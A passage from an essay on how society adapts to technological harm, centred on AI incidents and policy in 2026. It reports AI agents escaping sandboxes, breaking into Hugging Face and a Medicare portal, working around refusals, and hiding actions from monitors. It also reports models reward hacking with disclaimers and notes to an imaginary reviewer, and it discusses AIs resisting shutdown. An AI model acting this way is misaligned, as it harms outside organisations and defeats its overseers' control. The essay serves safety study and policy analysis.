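The cases also differ in how soon the harm stopped once people ended the practice. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days, which immediately prevented further crashes. When Britain stopped using asbestos, the fibres already in people's lungs continued to cause cancer for decades, and asbestos remained in the walls of schools and hospitals. The harm from CFCs also continues for decades after people stop using them.

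Adaptation also depended on who bore the harm. Pilots share the risk with their passengers, and airlines lose customers after a crash, so both have strong reasons to report problems. Asbestos companies could remain profitable for decades while other people became ill, which may explain their delay just as well as slow feedback does. Asbestos had nearly every disadvantage at once, so we cannot tell from its history which of them mattered most.

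### The missing cases

In their chapter on asbestos, Gee and Greenberg describe what they call the "pensioners' party fallacy". When one of them visited British factories in the 1980s, workers told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, and took them as proof that asbestos was safe. This overlooked the workers asbestos had killed, who could not attend.

The history of technology has the same problem, because if a technology had wiped out humanity, there would be no historians to study it. Suppose that a civilisation adopts ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of destroying it. About 35% of such civilisations would survive all ten. If the chance were only 1%, about 90% would survive. In either case, the survivors' history books would show that none of the ten technologies had destroyed them. Philosophers disagree about whether our own survival is evidence for the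 lower risk, since we could not have observed our own extinction. But we can't treat a record of survival like a series of tests whose failures we would have seen.

This problem is much smaller for limited harms. Many people remain alive after a boiler explosion to record the deaths, so we can calculate how dangerous steamboats were. We can also ask why people were slow to respond to dangers they survived. But we cannot learn from these five cases how often humanity would survive a danger capable of destroying it.

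Another kind of selection makes warnings look more reliable than they were. For *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency asked experts on known hazards when the first warnings appeared and what people did about them. After a disaster, researchers can usually find someone who predicted it. To measure how often warnings are right, they would also have to collect warnings about things that turned out to be harmless, and people tend to forget those warnings.

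Researchers can partly make up for the missing disasters by studying narrow escapes. Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the danger seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued that if industry had developed similar chemicals based on bromine, an ozone hole would have covered the whole world in every season by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

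## How people and institutions are adapting to AI

Users of language models often lack the quick feedback that helped make airliners safer. A customer who asks a kitchen shop's chatbot whether a pan works on an induction hob will find out if the answer was wrong when she first uses the pan, but if she asks which non-stick coating is best for her health, she may never learn whether the answer was right.

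### How well users predict a model

Anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a task has to predict how well it will do, usually from a few other tasks they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing what a model had got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes mattered more, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people chose to give it.

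For example, suppose the shop's owner hands over a job only when she is almost sure the model will get it right. She trusts a weak model only to look up orders, which it does well. A stronger model answers her tax questions correctly. She thinks counting the stock is easier, so she lets the model do that too, and it miscounts.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites two studies of how people predict the performance of language models. In one, people could use a person's performance on one task to predict how that person would do on another, but they did this poorly for a language model. In the other, people assumed that what is hard for people is hard for a model. In the paper's own experiment, people also expected an AI to choose as they would themselves.

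More experience does not reliably correct people's expectations of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it was not. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people were bad at predicting a chatbot's behaviour from its standing instructions, and reading its replies made their predictions worse. Seeing a display of the model's internal activity helped, especially when the display covered the whole conversation instead of a single exchange, but ordinary chatbots don't have this feature.

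Asking a model to explain itself may raise people's confidence in predicting its behaviour more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Because the sample is small, the true gain in accuracy could be somewhat larger or zero.

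### When people follow wrong advice

People can learn which assistant to trust if somebody tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth to measure how often participants still accepted the model's answer.

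| After each conversation | Followed the model that had been right | Followed the model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| People learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues treat the two figures in the bottom row as equal. Participants tended to rely heavily on a good assistant from the beginning and stopped only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

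People in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Real assistants are also rarely wrong every time. But when a model is right about most subjects and wrong about one, its users are in much the same position on that subject unless they can check its answers another way.

Merely having an assistant available may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could consult a mostly wrong AI almost stopped answering "I don't know". When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI, were right about a third as often, and felt more confident. Paying them for correct answers made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still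 admitted ignorance far less often than people without it.

Quick feedback is therefore the best-supported remedy. It can correct errors that nobody listed beforehand, but someone has to know the right answer and pass it on. The shop could tell its staff every Friday which of the agent's replies had turned out to be wrong. Its customers, who may ask only one question a year, would still get little feedback to learn from.

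### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can get feedback sooner by giving a new model to a few people first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. IT Brief UK reports one near miss, in which a command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop in one part of the system, but timed out before it ran. OpenAI later restored limited access with new controls, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around them.

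This is good evidence that staged access finds failures that tests miss, without anyone having to name them in advance. But a small trial can miss rare failures, and staff may use a model differently from the public.

OpenAI used a different kind of staging for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by others working on defence. This approach does require the developer to identify the danger, because it has to decide which abilities to hold back.

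OpenAI also monitors Astra after release. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task that another company runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Evidence on such monitors is mixed. Based on tests it ran after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack. Anthropic tried its monitors on records of several break-ins by its models. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but some that review records later missed the most worrying case. Both companies were testing against incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching a new one.

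### OpenAI's August pause

When a test or an incident reveals a problem, a pause gives the developer time to respond. OpenAI set out some of its conditions for pausing in its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. One threshold, called Critical, covers models that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might reach this level and that the company would slow the model's development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

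OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded when it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful outputs, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

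Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its AI development over safety for the first time. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company did not pause all research, training or products.

The written threshold helped to justify slowing Astra, but it had not prevented the Hugging Face attack. A threshold based on a named ability cannot prevent damage by models below it, and OpenAI had not placed either of the models involved in that attack at the Critical level.

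Some of the new rules also protect against dangers that nobody has described precisely. When the expanded monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not predicted an attack. In June, before this rule existed, staff let a test continue after an alarm, and agents in the same test attacked Hugging Face two weeks later.

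OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and that its new security requirements had caused great expense and delay. False alarms would add to the delay. Half an hour is also a long time for agents that can act many times a minute.

OpenAI offered test results as evidence of improvement. It gave its models hard tasks from the security evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the tests imitated a known incident, and in September OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

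### The September pause and how it ended

Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found several ways to do so, escaping their sandboxes, moving between systems, reaching the internet and communicating with agents that should have been isolated from them.

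OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred its research systems from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The pause at least gave OpenAI time to find previously unknown flaws, but we can't tell how many remain. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research described several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed everything affecting the safeguards on its public models, but they had not verified this.

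### How Anthropic changed its training

Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal tests, after its own models gained access to real computer systems during security tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It resumed them after adding a classifier that blocks escape attempts, strengthening isolation and setting new rules for outside testers. The testers must now confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around it.

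Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks scored by a program, for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting manual review or a better classifier.

These measures followed earlier corrections. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" even when no reviewer existed. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a copy saved before the model had learned these behaviours. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

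Anthropic then tested the effect of faulty environments by training a model on 80 faulty environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models behaved as badly. This test is stronger evidence than a comparison of two products, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the result. It does not show how much harm the month-long freeze prevented. Anthropic also admits that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty environments.

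The three-day rollback is an example of what Collingridge called a corrigible decision. Anthropic spotted the mistake early, had a saved copy to return to, and lost little by doing so. It only had to recognise that something was wrong, and did not need to predict that the model would start writing to an imaginary reviewer.

All these pauses were voluntary, and developers disagreed about when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. It called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace at the end of that month. A developer acting alone can make its own systems safer but cannot stop its rivals from continuing.

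### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have begun to require developers to report some incidents. The main duties come from the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027:

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | The Act requires no undue delay. The code sets limits of 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
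| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definitions. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted.

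The 72-hour reporting limit also starts only when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the agency responsible. If the law had covered the breach, the limit could have shortened the second delay but not the first. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that an April break-in by one of the company's models had gone undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the search that found the break-in.

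One company's report led another to check its records, which suggests that disclosure helps. There is little direct evidence about these laws because they are so new. Near-miss reporting in aviation is an encouraging precedent, but it depends on pilots being able to report mistakes without punishment. An AI developer that reports a serious incident may face an investigation or a lawsuit.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which can take place before an accident happens. Auditors can check whether a safeguard is running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the classifiers meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had identified this danger and built the classifiers to guard against it, but had not applied them everywhere. An auditor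 with a list of the company's systems might have found the gap sooner.

The pilot review by METR and Redwood shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's defences, but it doesn't show that every audit will. Under the weak steamboat law of 1838, boat owners paid the inspectors, who therefore had little reason to fail a boat. Auditors whom developers choose and pay could face the same conflict of interest. An auditor who only checks a company against its own list of dangers will not find a danger missing from the list, but one who is free to attack the system may.

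### Insurance against AI losses

Insurance can pay for harms that nobody predicted. A company's general liability policy usually covers broad kinds of loss, such as injury, property damage and defamation, without listing every cause. Until recently, such policies often covered losses caused by AI by default, because their wording did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover.

The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers are withdrawing cover for AI-related claims. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes claims for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms caused by the technology. Another excludes only claims such as defamation and false advertising and still covers physical harm, according to AI Central's *The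 coverage gap*. The insurer WR Berkley proposed much broader wording that would exclude claims tied to any actual or alleged use of AI.

An insurer can write an exclusion this broad without foreseeing what the AI will do, because it only has to name the technology. The customer then bears any unforeseen consequences.

Insurers are most worried that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, because thousands of companies use the same few models. Single mistakes worry them less. AI Central cites a case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, a mistake much like the shop agent's forbidden promises. A large insurer could survive even a claim of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon.

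Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs £100,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or £1 million in total, and can charge each shop £1,000 plus its expenses. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose all the shops use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a fault that affects them all. The expected loss is still £1 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing £100 million, or a hundred years of premiums. Knight thought that a firm with many cases could treat losses as a regular cost, but this works only if the losses do not all happen at once.

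The exclusions spread quickly, and by September they were on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). That month, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes. In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were still spreading and that most customers had not checked their cover.

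The law firm Jones Day argues in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many ordinary insurance policies should still pay for AI losses. For example, a policy for employment claims may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. The firm also says insurers are trying to sell separate AI policies.

There is no good evidence yet that either exclusions or separate policies make AI safer. Boiler insurers improved safety by inspecting what they covered, while insurers that refused to cover asbestos workers left the danger in place. An AI insurer could follow the example of the boiler insurers by requiring a cap on refunds or a record of the agent's actions. An exclusion might make the shop's owner more careful, but only if she notices it.

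### Preparing for one threat

The measures so far mostly try to control AI systems or divide up the cost when those systems fail. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask what the rest of society can do if dangerous abilities spread anyway. They expect controls on developers to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

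Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their adaptation measures act on the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack essential services. If the group cuts off a city's electricity, the use is the attack on the grid's computers, the initial harm is the blackout, and the impact includes deaths in hospitals that lose power.

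To avoid attacks on the power grid, governments could agree to track and prosecute groups that attempt them, and get better at detecting intruders. Prosecution may deter some attackers, but it does little against people who expect to die or escape, and it has no effect on an AI agent that attacks the grid by mistake while working on another task.

The electricity company could use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It wouldn't need to know who will attack. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw during the September pause in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security weakness, but they released the corrected version only after OpenAI reported the flaw. Each company that uses Brotli still has to install that version.

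To limit the harm from an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, hospitals can install backup generators and the city can practise restoring power. Generators already keep hospitals running during ordinary power cuts, so there is good reason to expect them to help after an attack. They also help when a storm or software fault that nobody predicted cuts the power. Planners have to foresee that the power might fail and that patients would need it, but they don't have to foresee the cause.

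Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim to have shown that they work. They describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They call the capacity to do this resilience. Wildavsky used the word for coping with unexpected dangers, whereas this cycle begins with a description of how a particular harm could happen. Incident reports can bring harms that people had not imagined into the cycle, but only after those harms have occurred.

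The cycle can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects, and that AI's part in a harm may be harder to trace. They warn that some AI harms could become permanent if nobody stops them early enough.

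## Whether people can live with unpredictable AI as they live with nature

Wolfram does not think anyone can guarantee that a powerful AI will behave well, but he doesn't conclude that it must end in disaster. People already live among processes they cannot predict, such as the weather, and in his 2023 essay Wolfram expects them to live with AI in much the same way. The argument has four steps:

1. AIs will run much of the world, because they will be cheaper or better than people, or because some decisions will come too fast for people to make.
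2. If these AIs perform irreducible computations, things will happen that nobody could predict and nobody can readily explain.
3. Many natural processes are irreducible too, and people have always lived with them on the strength of limited forecasts.
4. People can therefore coexist with AI, provided they build up civilisation so that its surprises "don't fundamentally matter".

Some of these surprises could be large. Wolfram imagines an AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. Nobody has shown that today's language models are irreducible, but the argument depends only on AIs surprising people, and many did in 2026.

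In Mangu-Ward's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), an interview for *Reason* magazine, Wolfram explained why people might accept such surprises. If people restrict an AI to doing only what they can predict, he said, "it can't do very much".

This trade-off is weaker than it sounds, because people can often predict the limits of a system without predicting what it does within them. A program that plans the kitchen shop's deliveries is useful because it finds routes no employee would have thought of, but a simple check can still confirm that every parcel is on a van and no driver works more than eight hours. The trade-off is harder to escape when an agent negotiates with suppliers by email. The owner wants it to propose terms she hadn't considered, and no simple check can show whether those terms are clever or ruinous.

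Wolfram's publishing company announced an ebook edition of the essay for summer 2026. Its contents list has no chapter on the AI incidents since the 2023 version, and the afterword is still titled "Looking at Some Actual Data". In the 2023 version, those data are about work and daily life. Just over half of American jobs were in agriculture in 1850, compared with a few per cent now, and big changes of this kind took decades. The way Americans divide up their day has stayed fairly stable over the past half century, even though computers came to outnumber people. This is reasonable evidence that people can adapt to slow changes in work, but it doesn't show much about how they would cope with sudden failures.

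### How AI differs from the weather

Wolfram himself points out a weakness in the comparison. Our ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years and acquired bodies, senses and ways of thinking that exploit its regularities. We have not evolved alongside AI, so he expects it to seem much less predictable than nature does.

He mainly proposes that we choose how to arrange our lives around AI. He notes that much of the modern world is predictable because people built it that way. A family in a heated house can manage with a less accurate weather forecast than a family in a tent. Similarly, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week has less to fear from a faulty AI, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

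People have not always coped well with nature. Plague killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. European civilisation survived, but the survivors would probably have said that the plague fundamentally mattered. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, before anyone had built a city, so civilisation has never had to cope with one.

Weather also does not adapt to defences, so building a sea wall does not change the path of the next storm. Suppose the shop's warehouse has 100 windows and staff forget to lock one. A gust of wind that pushes on one window at random opens the unlocked one 1% of the time, but a burglar who tries them all gets in every time. OpenAI's agent was more like the burglar when it worked around the Medicare portal's refusals.

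Some parts of nature adapt, such as bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics, and people have so far coped with this, though with difficulty. But resistance arises through random mutation and selection over many generations, while an AI agent can try another approach within seconds.

Past extremes are a better guide to nature than to a changing technology. If the odds of a flood of any given size stay the same from year to year, the chance that next year's largest flood will exceed every flood in a century of records is about 1%. Climate change makes such records less reliable. The best AI models break the record for capability almost every year.

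The same goes for extinction. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so by the rule of three we can rule out a constant natural risk of extinction above about 1 in 100,000 a year, though if we had gone extinct, nobody would be here to observe it. Four years of living with ChatGPT and its successors rule out only a constant risk above about 53% a year. That limit is high because so short a record is almost no evidence, and it doesn't suggest that the actual risk is anywhere near 53%.

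Wolfram also argues that no single AI could dominate all the others. Whatever a system achieves, some other possible system would exceed it, so he expects an "ecosystem" of AIs with no overall winner. But the better system may exist only in theory. A chess program can beat every human player without being the best possible program, and an AI could likewise overpower people without being unbeatable. Many AIs also won't necessarily keep one another in check. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face. Wolfram accepts that the present concentration of AI in a few systems may be dangerous before any balance emerges.

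AI should be easier to live with than the weather in one respect, because people can sometimes reverse what goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, was able to discard three days of training when a model developed unwanted behaviour. People have this advantage only while they can still intervene. Wolfram observes that human law has ways to patch its mistakes, and that there would be no way to do so if AIs ran everything autonomously under a fixed constitution.

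### Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In November 2024, Wolfram talked for more than four hours with Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). According to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a listener's summary, much of the early conversation was tangential, and the two found common ground by the fourth hour.

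Neither Wolfram nor Yudkowsky expects people to foresee the individual steps of a powerful AI. Wolfram argues that there is no shortcut to predicting what an irreducible system will do, and Yudkowsky argues that a weaker mind cannot reliably find a stronger one's best moves. Irreducibility therefore does not explain why they disagreed about extinction.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagreed mostly about goals. Yudkowsky argued that AI is hard to align with human values and may acquire goals that conflict with them. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared.

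If Wolfram is right, AI's surprises should be like those of nature, which are sometimes terrible but not aimed at anyone. If Yudkowsky is right, people can predict the result of a capable AI's actions without predicting each step, much as a weak chess player can predict that she will lose to a champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. An AI with almost any ambitious goal could use land, energy and computers that people need, and it might also have reason to stop them from switching it off.

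According to New Savanna, Wolfram said he considers the universe smarter than he is. In that sense he has lived with a superior intelligence all his life, but the universe isn't competing with him for anything.

Irreducibility would also limit what an AI could foresee. Its plans might fail for reasons it had not predicted, and a war or a financial market might surprise it as much as anyone. This gives people some hope, though an AI that could try many times would not need a plan that was certain to work.

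Neither Wolfram's conclusion nor Yudkowsky's follows from the theory of computation. To choose between them, we would need to know what goals training produces and how much power an AI could gain. According to listeners, Wolfram said near the end of their discussion that he could be convinced, but he asked for firmer calculations than Yudkowsky had offered.

### The case for resilience

Wolfram says little about how to build a civilisation that can cope with surprises. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give more detailed advice in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to be as important as electricity but to change society gradually, because people and organisations take time to adopt it.

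They do not use "normal" to mean predictable. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, while many widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not happened. They also pointed to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about the technology but much less accurate about its effects on society. They concluded that institutions would have to respond quickly to unforeseen effects.

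Their main recommendation is resilience, which for them includes preparing before a harm occurs so that it does less damage. They divide the measures into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.
- Building up technical expertise in government and funding research on risks.
- Setting up early warnings, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

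The fourth group would spread AI more widely, for example through models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations because, when many products depend on the same model, one weakness exposes them all. Computer worms spread this way among machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

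Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would. Until then, it would have been sensible to treat the threat as real, so calling a risk speculative is not a reason to prepare less for it.

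They also argue that ordinary caution would stop a dangerous AI early. A system has to work reliably on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never earn that trust. A sensible firm would introduce the shop's agent in this way, but the argument is less reassuring about agents that recognise tests and behave better in them.

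The incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had decided to trust them with anything important. However, the damage was small in both cases, and Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor think should be the main form of protection.

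In a later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, even if a society kept most of its jobs.

### When there may be no second attempt

Resilience depends on surviving a failure and learning from it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people may not survive the most important failure and so could not learn from it. Developers can correct an AI's mistakes while it is too weak to resist or to do irreparable harm. Once an AI is strong enough to defeat them, their control methods have to work the first time, even though they could test those methods only on weaker systems.

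Engineers can't bring a space probe back for repairs, so they rely on ground tests, which help only as far as they reproduce conditions in space. The Comet airliner's pressure tests were misleading because an earlier test had strengthened the cabin section. An AI's good behaviour when rebellion would fail may likewise be poor evidence of how an AI would behave when rebellion could succeed.

The strongest reason for doubt is that AI may not cross this line in one jump. If abilities grow in small steps, the last system that people can correct will closely resemble the first one they cannot, and earlier failures will give warning. The attack on Hugging Face was such a warning, because it showed that agents would cooperate in an unauthorised attack while still too weak to cause a catastrophe. But small steps help only if developers notice the warnings and fix the cause. If they correct only the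 behaviour their monitors detect, the rest may remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor would add that an AI's power depends on what people let it control as well as how intelligent it is. Without money, accounts or access to machines, even a very clever AI could do little. This is a reason to restrict access, though OpenAI's agents gained some of their access by breaking in.

Precaution can be worthwhile even if disaster is not certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares show only that a first failure could be the last. How likely that is depends on the same questions about goals and power on which Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagreed.

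### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a course between stopping AI and relying on recovery. He called on developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

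This worry rests on his judgement of the trend. It is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, so other experts could reasonably estimate a much longer or shorter time.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach developers much about dangerous agents. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show how such agents go wrong, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

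His plan has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part on its own.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would admit such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He had told staff he worried that competitors would not coordinate, Devor reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. President Trump, however, refused to slow down, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which also quotes a Chinese newspaper that saw the plan as an attempt to hold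 China back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His company, Anthropic, sells AI and so has an interest in that conclusion.

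Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI self-improvement changes much, because they believe the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design. They may be right about how fast hospitals and banks will change. But agents under test have already harmed outsiders, so faster progress inside a laboratory can create danger before the rest of society adopts the technology.

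Building new AI models less often mainly gives developers more time between failures. Suppose they need a year to trace and correct a new kind of fault. If they build a new generation of models every four months, three more generations may have the fault before they finish, compared with one if they build a new generation each year.

### Which failures leave room for recovery

The table applies the five conditions for relying on recovery to the flattering update of 2025, the botnet that Amodei fears, and an AI that people can no longer correct:

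| Condition | Flattering update | Botnet run by agents | AI beyond correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the harm | Yes, within days | Probably, once services fail | Perhaps too late |
| The harm is bounded | For society, yes | Uncertain | No |
| People can trace the cause | Yes, to one recent change | With difficulty | Perhaps, but it may not help |
| People can stop it | Yes, by restoring the old version | Only by clearing many computers | No |
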